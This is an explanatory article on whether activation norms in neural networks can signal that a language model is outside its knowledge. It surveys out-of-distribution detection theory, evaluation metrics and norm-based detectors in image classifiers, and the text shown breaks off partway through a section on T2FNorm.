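# Can activation norms tell when a language model is outside its knowledge?

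## What are activation norms, and what does it mean to be outside a model's knowledge?

An activation norm is the length of the vector that a neural network computes for an input at one of its layers. Networks that classify images often compute shorter vectors for images unlike those they were trained on. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that use this difference in norm to reject unknown faces and to tell a person from the background.

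A similar warning would be useful for language models, the networks behind chatbots. When a question falls outside what a model learned in training, the model often produces a hallucination, a fluent answer that is false or unsupported. If the model's internal vectors were also shorter on such questions, a developer could measure their length and withhold the answer whenever it fell below some minimum. The idea is easy to try, but judging whether it works requires knowing what these vectors are and how researchers evaluate a detector. It also requires deciding what "outside its knowledge" means, since the phrase covers several situations that call for different detectors.

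### Hidden states and their length

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there:

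new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts this view of the transformer. The residual stream's value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Researchers who study image classifiers call the corresponding vector a feature vector and its length the feature norm.

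A simple classifier computes one such vector per picture at each layer, whereas a language model computes one per token at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) examine in *At the Edge of Understanding*, has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. A question of twenty tokens therefore produces 640 hidden states, each with its own norm, so a researcher has to choose which token and layer to measure.

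After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts those scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again to get the next one. The prompt point is the last token of the question, where the hidden states reflect the whole question but the model hasn't generated any of the answer yet.

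Researchers have partly traced how facts reach the last token of a prompt. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Early layers add attributes of Obama to the vectors for his name, attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token, and the upper layers extract "Honolulu" from it. The subject's name and the last token are therefore the two natural places to take a measurement.

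The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, so the L1 norm of (3, −4, 0) is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. The L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which here is √(9 + 16) = 5. The vector (5, 0, 0) also has an L2 norm of 5, but its L1 norm is only 5, so which of two inputs counts as larger can depend on the norm. Park and colleagues build their theory on the L1 norm, while Cheang and colleagues, and Müller and Hein (2025) in *Mahalanobis++*, use the L2 norm.

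### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector can use the norm as a score and reject any input whose score falls below a threshold. In image work, the goal is usually to reject out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, and accept in-distribution (ID) ones. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a photo of an airplane is OOD. The detector makes an error if it accepts the airplane or rejects an ID photo of a cat. Raising the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, and if the scores of the two groups overlap, no threshold eliminates both.

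Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often evaluate the score without fixing one. The common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a model knows the answers to three questions, whose norms are 10, 9 and 7, but not to two others, whose norms are 8 and 6. That gives six pairs of a known and an unknown question. The known question has the higher norm in every pair except 7 and 8, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.0.

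A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 can still let through many OOD inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID inputs pass. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses it alongside AUROC. In the toy example, at least 95% of the three known questions means all three, so the threshold has to be 7. The unknown question with norm 8 then passes too, which is half of the unknown questions, so the FPR95 is 50%.

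AUROC and FPR95 mean little unless the reader knows which cases counted as positive and which as negative. *Average of Pruning* (2023) uses both metrics for two tasks. In OOD detection, the negatives are OOD inputs, and in misclassification detection, they are inputs the classifier got wrong. A score can do well on one task and badly on the other.

### Abstention and its price

The purpose of a warning is usually to let a language model abstain. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and it also counts partial forms, such as declining and then offering a guess. A model may have reason to abstain because the question has no answer, because the model is likely to get it wrong, or because answering would conflict with human values. Activation norms are of interest mainly in the second case.

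By default, language models abstain less often than they should. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models questions that had no answer or lacked the necessary context. At the end of the prompt, they compared the model's highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an "I don't know". The answer token scored higher for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions. The higher-scoring option matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases, so the decision can largely be read before the model writes its first word.

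The alternative is to let an outside rule stop the answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, grade any such arrangement by two quantities: coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Moving the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. In the toy example, suppose the model answers its three known questions correctly and its two unknown ones wrongly:

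| Lowest norm answered | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40% | 0% |
| 8 | 60% | 33% |
| 7 | 80% | 25% |
| 6 | 100% | 40% |

Risk dips between the second row and the third because the question with norm 7 is one the model knows.

A fair comparison of how well models choose when to abstain holds coverage, the share of questions answered, fixed. Mixing coverage with risk, the error rate on those answers, is a common mistake. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the first gives right answers 4.95% of the time and wrong answers 0.05% of the time, while the second gives right answers 72% of the time and wrong answers 8% of the time. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only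 its most confident 5%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that risk is undefined for a system that never answers, so the comparison also requires some coverage.

### Odd input, unfamiliar subject, wrong answer

A question can be "outside a model's knowledge" because it is unlike the training data, its subject is unfamiliar to the model, or the model answers it incorrectly. One of these can easily be true without the others. In the table, the misspelled question is invented, and the prompts about Brenda Johnston and Barack Obama, with their completions, come from Cheang and colleagues.

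| Input | Model's completion | Unlike training data? | Unfamiliar subject? | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whst is tge capitsl of Frsnce? | Paris | Yes | No | No |
| Brenda Johnston was born in the city of | Portland | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama was born in the city of | Chicago | No | No | Yes |

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) divide out-of-distribution inputs into covariate shifts, which leave the right answer unchanged (a cartoon of a cat is still a cat), and semantic shifts, which introduce a class the classifier was not trained on. A misspelling is a covariate shift. They also argue that the usual detectors don't test directly for either kind. Detectors based on feature vectors test whether an input's vector is far from those of the training data, and detectors based on output scores test whether the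 classifier is unsure which label to choose. If a classifier is trained on cats and dogs, an image of an airplane can go undetected by both if it shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

It is hard even to say which inputs are OOD for a language model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) observes that training on text from across the web has blurred the boundary. Suresh and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on synthetic children's stories with essentially no typos, so any typo would be new to it. They then tested full-sized models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with typos added. When 5% of the words had a typo, GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. GPT-4o mini still answered 68.8% of the questions correctly when three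 quarters of the words had a typo.

Odd input lowers accuracy, sometimes by a lot, but a rule that refused every garbled question would have rejected more right answers from GPT-4o mini than wrong ones. Models that take images as well as text behave similarly. On one set of out-of-distribution images in *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o answered correctly 65% of the time.

**Unfamiliar subject.** The prompt about Brenda Johnston is in ordinary English, but the model lacks information about her. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the hidden states of language models that mark whether the model recognises a name. By pushing hidden states along these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent details about people it did not. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar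 mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" signal that suppresses this default, whereas an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin leaves it in place. If the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the signal can still suppress the default, and the model then makes up an answer.

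A model's familiarity with a subject is therefore only a rough guide to whether it knows a particular fact about it. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 791,060 individual facts from Arabic Wikipedia. It sampled eight answers to each question and called a fact known if at least 75% of the valid answers were correct, weak if at least 25% were, and unknown otherwise. Even on the tenth of facts with the most-viewed subjects, each model had an unknown rate of at least 58%. A model can also answer some questions about an unfamiliar subject. For example, it can correctly say that Brenda Johnston was not the first person on the moon even if it has no information about her.

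A **wrong answer** is what a user cares about, and it need not involve anything unfamiliar. Obama's name appears near "Chicago" so often in training text that a model can give Chicago as his birthplace, using the same association that would correctly place his career there. Cheang and colleagues, who argue that hidden states reflect recall more than truth, sorted LLaMA-3-8B's errors by how strongly each answer depended on the subject's name. By that measure, about one error in six relied on a strong association with the subject. A detector could identify every unfamiliar subject and still miss these errors.

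A model sometimes gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then reworded the prompts without changing the meaning. Some of the rewordings produced false answers.

### Why look inside at all

The obvious way to catch a doubtful answer is to use the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words it produced, its stated certainty, or the agreement among several sampled answers. A confidence-free signal is a score computed from the hidden states without using the output probabilities or the stated confidence. Activation norms are one example, and they need no labels. Another is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with labelled examples.

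Such a signal would be useful partly because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In experiments by Simhi and colleagues, 9% to 43% of the hallucinations that occurred despite the model having the right knowledge came with high certainty. A confidence threshold would not catch these. The Obama example gives some reason to doubt that hidden states do any better on the same cases.

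The other reason is computing time. A signal at the prompt point needs one forward pass, which is a single run of the question through the layers, and no generated text. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that sampling eight answers to every question in their collection, in Arabic and English, takes about 39 hours for a 12-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight H100 processors. Reading the hidden state of each question's last token would take less than an hour.

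A score taken at the prompt point cannot identify which of the eight sampled answers to a question to withhold. All eight start from the same hidden state there, yet for one of their "weak" facts, some are right and others wrong. The score could at best reflect how often the model gets the question right.

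## Why do classifiers often give unfamiliar inputs smaller norms?

Researchers noticed the effect before anyone had explained it. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then tested it on images from classes it hadn't been trained on. In the last hidden layer, the mean feature norm was 94.9 for the digits and 32.3 for the unfamiliar images. The standard deviations were 27.5 and 18.5, so the two groups overlapped. Park and colleagues credit this work as the first to use the feature norm to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

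Dhamija and colleagues then trained a classifier to strengthen this effect. A classifier gives each class a logit, a raw score that it later converts into a probability. If the final layer has no bias terms (learned constants added regardless of the input), a feature vector of length zero gives every class a logit of zero and therefore the same probability, which is a sensible response to an unknown object. Their "objectosphere" loss adds a penalty that grows with the feature norm of images from a set of background examples, and another for known-class images whose norm falls below a chosen minimum. With this loss, the mean norms were 76.8 for known classes and 2.2 for unknown ones.

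Ordinary training uses no background examples, so it is less obvious why it produces a weaker version of the same gap. Equal probabilities don't require a short vector because, as Dhamija and colleagues point out, a vector of any length at right angles to all the class weights also gives equal logits. The gap also can't be explained just by training lengthening the vectors of the images it uses. When Park and colleagues trained a network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, norms fell overall but the gap between ID and OOD images remained.

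### Vectors that miss the weights

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) traces the gap to the weight matrices. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After training, each matrix responds strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest. The vectors of training images lie mostly along the strong directions, while those of OOD images lie less along them.

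Suppose a matrix doubles the first coordinate of a vector and multiplies the second by 0.1. It maps a training image's vector from (5, 0) to (10, 0). It maps an OOD image's vector, which also has length 5, from (3, 4) to (6, 0.4), which has length of about 6. If the same thing happens at several layers, little of the OOD input remains near the output, and the biases largely determine the prediction.

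The biases are the same for every input, so predictions on very unfamiliar inputs should drift towards one constant. Kang and colleagues find that this constant is usually close to the optimal constant solution, the best single prediction for a network that had to ignore its input:

c* = the value of c that minimises (1/N) Σ loss(c, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the training labels. For a classifier trained in the usual way on 70% cats and 30% dogs, the optimal constant solution is a probability of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

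They tested this drift on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. For each test set, they trained a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. Their OOD score was the average probability this model assigned to the correct source, from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1. As the score rose, the predictions of both the convolutional networks and DistilBERT, a small transformer that classified Amazon reviews, moved closer to the optimal constant solution.

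Some of the networks predicted a number together with a variance to express their uncertainty, and the predicted variance grew as the inputs became stranger. This is consistent with outputs moving towards the optimal constant solution, which has a high variance for these networks. The simpler explanation, that all outputs shrink towards zero on strange inputs, would not produce this growth.

The text result is weaker evidence than it looks. Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only those reviews from new users that the model had misclassified. Classifiers often make less confident predictions on inputs they misclassify, whether or not the user is new, so the change in predictions may not be due to unfamiliarity. Kang and colleagues also measured norms only in image models.

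Those measurements cover each step of the mechanism. They used a four-layer network for handwritten digits, which they rotated by increasing angles, and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to which they added noise. Write φ for the vector entering a layer and W for the layer's weight matrix. The first quantity compares how much survives the multiplication:

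average of ‖Wφ‖² over OOD images ÷ average of ‖Wφ‖² over training images

In the later layers, this ratio fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with depth. In the toy example, the ratio is 36.16/100, or about 0.36.

The second quantity is the share of φ's squared length that lies along the directions to which W responds most strongly. It also fell as the images became stranger. In the toy example, the share is 100% for the training image and 9/25, or 36%, for the OOD image.

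Finally, they set the product Wφ to zero at a late layer and let the biases and the remaining layers produce an output. This output closely matched the optimal constant solution. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes.

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale vectors and could erase differences in length, but Kang and colleagues found similar trends with and without them. They trained otherwise identical networks with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation and with neither, on both the digits and CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's values across a batch of examples, and layer normalisation rescales the values within one example's vector. The result is less surprising given that they measured norms after the multiplication. In the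 toy example, both vectors have length 5 before that step and differ in length only after it. Transformers complicate the matter because their blocks add to a running sum.

The mechanism is a tendency and can fail. Kang and colleagues themselves found images, including some altered to fool the classifier, whose norms rose.

### What the theorems prove

The proofs use a much simpler network than the experiments do. It has L weight matrices with ReLUs between them, m neurons per layer, and a single output f(x) that is positive for one class and negative for the other. It has no normalisation layers and, except in one result, no biases. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

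Proposition 4.1 gives a lower bound for familiar inputs. Suppose the network classifies all N training examples correctly with a margin of at least γ, so that yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ γ, where the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, the vectors f_j(x) at any layer j satisfy

average of ‖f_j(x)‖ over ID inputs ≥ (1/C₀) · (γ − error)

where the error is of order √(log(1/δ)/N) + C₁ log m/(Nγ), up to logarithmic factors. The reasoning is short. The output has to be at least γ in size on the training examples, and the layers after j can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most C₀ in total. The vector at layer j therefore can't be much shorter than γ/C₀ on average. The constant C₁ must be at least C₀ to the power 3L/2, which for C₀ = 2 and ten layers is 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The bound is informative only when the training set is large enough to outweigh it.

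Theorem 4.1 concerns OOD inputs. It builds on earlier proofs that gradient flow favours the smallest weights that still separate the training examples by the required margin. In deep, wide networks, such weights form matrices of nearly rank one, meaning that each responds to almost a single direction. Let A_j be the projection that keeps only the part of a vector along the direction for layer j. Suppose also that some smaller network already meets the conditions of the proposition with γ = 1. For a deeper and wider network trained to convergence, the theorem states that

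if the average of ‖A_j f_j(x)‖ over OOD inputs is at most ε at any layer j,

then the average of |f(x)| over OOD inputs is at most about C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) · √((L+1)/L)).

An OOD input thus has to follow a narrow path through every layer for its output to stay large. But the bound alone doesn't force the output close to zero. With C₂ fixed, the second term in the brackets approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, which is as large as the margin on the training examples. An earlier line of the proof contains a tighter term that does vanish with depth.

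The theorem also assumes, without proof, the crucial premise that OOD vectors miss the narrow direction. Kang and colleagues only hypothesise that they do, reasoning that training never optimised the network for such inputs. The measured overlap with the weight matrices supports the hypothesis for rotated digits and noisy photographs, but the proof doesn't rule out an unfamiliar input whose vector lies along the narrow direction.

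To explain the drift to a constant, they add one bias to the final layer. Proposition 4.2 shows that this bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the margin points, the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. If the margin points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution. If most of them come from one class, the bias may not approximate that solution.

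### A classifier hidden in the layer

Park and colleagues offer a different explanation, arguing that the L1 norm of a layer's vector is close to the top logit of a second classifier hidden in the same layer. A small norm would then be a form of low confidence.

Let a be the activation vector at some layer. ReLU either keeps a number or replaces it with zero, so for any one input, the rest of the network multiplies a by a single matrix C. The ordinary logits are Ca, with one row of C for each class. Replacing every positive entry of C with +1 and every other entry with −1 gives a matrix B, and the hidden classifier's logits are Ba.

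In a simple example, three neurons respond to pointed ears, fur and a long muzzle. The row of B for cats is (1, 1, −1) and the row for dogs is (−1, 1, 1). These rows are fixed here, although in a real network they can change with the input. A picture of a cat gives a = (3, 1, 0), so the hidden logit for cat is 3 + 1 − 0 = 4 and the hidden logit for dog is −3 + 1 + 0 = −2. The L1 norm of a is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. It equals the top logit because the row for cats has +1 for every active neuron, and its −1 is multiplied by the inactive neuron's zero.

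Training encourages this match. To raise the logit of the correct class, it strengthens neurons with positive weights for that class and suppresses those with negative weights. Theorem 3 bounds the difference that remains when the match is imperfect. For any class k, with b_k as its row of B,

0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − b_k·a ≤ ‖a‖∞ · ‖sign(a) − b_k‖₁

where ‖a‖∞ is the largest absolute value in a, and sign(a) has +1 for each active neuron and −1 for each inactive one. The left-hand inequality holds because multiplying a number by +1 or −1 can't make it larger than its absolute value. On the right, each neuron whose sign disagrees with the row adds 2 to the second factor.

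An airplane might give a = (0.5, 0, 0.5), with a norm of 1 and hidden logits of 0 for both cat and dog. Its signs are (1, −1, 1), which differ from the row for cats in two places, so the bound is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The actual difference between the norm and the cat logit is 1.

So OOD images have smaller norms than ID images if their top hidden logit, plus the error, is still below the top hidden logit of every ID image. Park and colleagues explain why the norm follows confidence, but they rely on earlier theory, which has its own conditions, for the claim that classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs. If they are right, the norm is confidence-free only in that computing it doesn't require the output probabilities.

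Experiments by Park and colleagues support the approximation. In a network with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden classifiers became more accurate during training, and the difference between the norm and the top hidden logit shrank. In an 18-layer network, however, the hidden classifier's top logit detected OOD inputs better than the L1 norm did, with an average AUROC of 0.942 against 0.924 across five OOD datasets. The norm doesn't count neurons that are correctly inactive, so Park and colleagues propose a "negative-aware" norm that does.

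The theorem doesn't require the classes to be meaningful. To test this, Park and colleagues trained the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 images with five kinds of label and compared the L1 norms of ID images with those of images from six other datasets. They counted a result as carrying over to new CIFAR-10 images if the AUROC was about as good for them as for the training images.

| Labels used in training | Higher norms for training images than for OOD images? | Carries over to new ID images? |
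|---|---|---|
| True classes | Yes | Yes |
| A separate label for each image | Yes | No |
| A separate label for each image, shared with altered copies of it | Yes | Yes |
| One of two labels, chosen at random | Yes | No |
| The same label for every image | No | No effect to carry over |

Random labels were enough to raise the norms of training images above those of OOD images, because the network still had to learn to distinguish some images from others. When all images shared one label, the network did not have to distinguish them, and almost the same neurons were active for every image. The other four kinds of label produced varied patterns of activity.

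A high norm can therefore reflect familiarity with a particular image or with a kind of image. If the network is trained on random labels, a high norm mostly identifies memorised images, and the cats seen in training do little to raise the norm of a new cat photograph. If it is trained on true classes, or on labels that group each image with its altered copies, new images of the same kind also get higher norms. A detector for unfamiliar subjects needs this second effect, but comparing only training images with OOD images can't distinguish it from memorisation.

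### Missing features

According to *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022), training a classifier creates features that are useful for the known classes. A new kind of object activates fewer of these features, so its activation vector is shorter. Its logits are also lower, because the logit for class k is a weighted sum of the activations, Σ w_kj z_j, where z_j is the activation of feature j and w_kj is its weight for that class. The paper proposes that detectors based on the highest logit work mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the detectors respond to anything new in the image.

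Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, an image from a known class activated about 10 features above a threshold of 1, while an image from a new class activated about 6. The shorter vectors therefore had fewer strongly active features. Shrinking every feature by the same factor could also explain this difference, although it would not necessarily push any feature below the threshold.

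In a second experiment, researchers tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. They trained an image classifier on eight classes of objects, including dogs, boats and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred only the object in test images of the known classes. If a feature's activation fell, it must have depended on the object. Finally, they measured how much object features and background features each lowered the highest logit on images of the held-out classes, compared with their average contributions on images of the known classes.

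In the image with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the object and favour the class accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that are normally inactive when the object is present, and count against the class when active, accounted for another 1.1, and the remaining features for less than 0.2 in total. Across all 857 images of held-out classes, the object features that favour a class explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score. The detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.67, so many unfamiliar objects must have activated enough object features to pass as familiar.

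The hypothesis implies that hiding part of a familiar object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer replaced the known objects with blurred versions, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to guessing. The hypothesis also implies that learning more specific features should make new classes easier to detect. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, and another on the same 10 plus 80 more. The AUROC for detecting the 10 classes that neither network had seen was 0.757 for the first and 0.886 for the second, even though the score ignored the logits of the extra classes.

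Another of their tests is less conclusive. It compared the highest logit with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the nearest class average, scaled by how much the training data vary in each direction. They predicted that the logit would do better because it counts only features relevant to a class, while the distance counts them all. With six known and four new CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC was 0.883 for the logit and 0.597 for the distance. Park and colleagues found the reverse when the unfamiliar images came from other datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.868 for the logit and 0.922 for the distance. Some OOD images evidently do have unusual feature vectors, which a detector can use.

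On maps of the feature space, Dietterich and Guyer saw the known classes form clusters away from the centre, with the new classes mostly left in the middle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had explained this pattern by following the vectors during training. Before training, the vectors of all images lie close to one point, F*. Each training step changes the network's parameters to move the vectors of the training images, and it moves the vector of any other image x as well. How far depends on

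Θ(x, x_m) is the product of two gradients with respect to the parameters, one of the feature vector of x and the other of the feature vector of the training image x_m.

If the two images depend on the parameters in similar ways, x moves along with x_m. If x resembles none of the training images in this sense, it stays near F*. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Huang and colleagues found that the vectors of digits and of clothing images were indistinguishable at the start of training. The digits' vectors then moved faster and ended up farther away.

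The detector measures how far an input's feature vector is from F*, a point estimated by feeding the network random noise. That distance equals the feature norm only if F* is the zero vector. If F* lies elsewhere, the feature vector of an unfamiliar image can stay exactly where it started and still have a large norm.

### Familiar features in a new combination

All of these explanations can account for the smaller norm of an object that has little in common with the training data. They lead to different predictions when every part of the input is familiar and only the combination is new. This case matters for language models, which can recognise a famous name and still lack a particular fact about the person.

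Dietterich and Guyer predict from the familiarity hypothesis that a new object will go undetected if the photograph also contains a known object, because the known object will activate its usual features. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately, but this would not help when one object combines the features of several classes.

In the three-neuron example, an animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle might give a = (2, 1, 2). Its L1 norm is 5, higher than the ordinary cat's 4. Its hidden logits are 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 for cat and −2 + 1 + 2 = 1 for dog. The norm is high but the hidden classifier is unsure, because the animal's pattern of active neurons matches neither row. The guarantee from Park and colleagues doesn't cover this case, because the error bound is 2 × 2 = 4, and adding it to the top logit gives 5, which is above the ordinary cat's 4. A detector based on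 the highest logit could flag the animal as unfamiliar, but one based on the norm would accept it.

The mechanism described by Kang and colleagues doesn't give a single prediction for a new animal with both cat and dog features. If two vectors lie along directions that a weight matrix responds to, so does their sum, and nothing in the mechanism would make the matrix shrink it. But features that favour opposite classes may cancel in later layers. In the theorem's two-class network, cat features push the output one way and dog features push it the other, so the output could be near zero even if the vectors in earlier layers were long. Whether the norm gave any warning would then depend on the layer where it was measured. Training dynamics don't give a single prediction either, because the new animal would move with both the cats and the dogs, and its distance from F* would depend on whether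 those movements agreed.

None of these papers tests recombined features directly. The nearest evidence comes from new classes that closely resemble known ones. Dietterich and Guyer tested a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes against an easy set and a hard set, each with 1,000 new classes. The AUROC of the highest logit was 0.82 on the easy set and 0.73 on the hard one. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake such similar classes for known ones with high confidence. Deliberate changes to an image can exploit the same weakness. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* that small changes easily raise the highest logit of an unfamiliar image.

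## How well do norms work as detectors in image models, and when do they fail?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built several detectors around the feature norm, and some beat the standard methods of the time on common benchmarks. None simply measured the norm at the last layer of an ordinary network, where it can do poorly. Later work on larger models found a more basic problem. Natural images from outside the training classes can have longer feature vectors than familiar images, so a detector that rejects short vectors may accept the unfamiliar ones.

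### Choosing where to measure

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Yu, Shin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, out-of-distribution images produced strong activity in the last block of layers, and their norms there overlapped with those of in-distribution images. The two groups were much easier to separate one block earlier. The paper's detector therefore uses NormRatio to choose the block and FeatureNorm to measure the norm.

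In a convolutional network, a block outputs a stack of M channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. FeatureNorm replaces negative numbers with zero, computes the L2 norm of each channel, and averages the results:

FeatureNorm(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ √(Σ max(zᵢ, 0)²)

Here zᵢ is the i-th channel, and the inner sum runs over its positions. If one channel contains (3, 4, −2, 0) and another contains (0, −1, 0, 1), their norms are 5 and 1, and FeatureNorm is 3. The detector rejects an image whose FeatureNorm is below a threshold.

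A developer usually doesn't have examples of the OOD images that the network will receive, so NormRatio creates substitutes by cutting each training image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. The shuffled image keeps the original colours and textures but no longer shows an intact object. For each block, NormRatio divides the FeatureNorm of the original image by that of the shuffled version and averages this ratio over the training set. The detector uses the block with the highest average.

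The chosen block was the second-to-last in three of the six networks, the third-to-last in one, and the last in two. The table compares FeatureNorm with the best of five detectors that use the network's outputs. Each figure is an average over six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 or four for ImageNet, and lower is better.

| Network | Training images | FPR95 of FeatureNorm | FPR95 of best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
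| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| WRN28 | CIFAR-10 | 13.5% | 28.7% |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 46.5% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 35.5% | 31.4% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 27.6% | 53.5% |
| MobileNetV3 | ImageNet | 35.6% | 49.4% |

These averages hide large differences between datasets. With WRN28, FeatureNorm accepted only 4% of photographs of house numbers but 49% of the scenes in Places365. A detector based on the logits accepted 39% of those scenes, so FeatureNorm did worse there despite its much better average.

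### Counting the active neurons

The negative-aware norm from Park and colleagues addresses the weakness mentioned in the previous section, that the L1 norm doesn't count neurons that are correctly inactive. It divides the L1 norm by the number of active neurons:

negative-aware norm = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₀

where ‖a‖₀ is the number of non-zero entries in the activation vector a. With ReLU, this is the average activation of the neurons that are active. An image scores highly if it activates a few neurons strongly.

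The three-neuron example from the previous section (pointed ears, fur and a long muzzle) shows the difference:

| Image | Activations | L1 norm | Negative-aware norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 |
| Animal with a cat's ears and a dog's muzzle | (2, 1, 2) | 5 | 1.67 |
| Airplane | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |

Unlike the L1 norm, the negative-aware norm ranks the mixed animal below the cat, so the extra term could help with such mixtures.

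The term greatly improved detection on ImageNet. Park and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with a projection head, a small extra network on top of the main one, and measured activations in the head's hidden layer. Across four OOD datasets, the plain L1 norm had an average AUROC of 0.580, not much better than guessing, while the negative-aware norm had 0.923. FPR95 fell from 95.2% to 31.6%.

Most of that improvement comes from the count of active neurons. In a wider test of this network with seven OOD datasets, the average AUROC was 0.604 for the L1 norm, 0.844 for a score that used only the count, and 0.874 for the two combined.

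The result depends heavily on the layer. In a ResNet-50 without a projection head, Park and colleagues measured the pooled features, which average each channel over the whole image. The plain L1 norm had an AUROC of 0.871, and dividing the norm by the count lowered the AUROC slightly to 0.863. They argue that the count carries little information in the pooled layer because the network can't easily turn off individual units there.

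The negative-aware norm is also weak on some images that look very unlike the training data. On close-up photographs of textures, its AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.970 for SSD, a distance-based detector that doesn't need class labels. Park and colleagues attribute this to the norm's link with classifier confidence, which can be too high on inputs far from the training data. The two scores complement each other. Dividing the SSD distance by the negative-aware norm lowered the average FPR95 over the four datasets to 27.5%, from 42.9% for SSD alone and 31.6% for the norm alone.

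### Training with the norm removed

A third approach changes how the network learns. In 2024, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, in *T2FNorm*, trained classifiers that could not use the length of the feature vector. During training, each vector φ passes through a rescaling step before it reaches the final layer:

h = φ / (τ‖φ‖), with τ = 0.1

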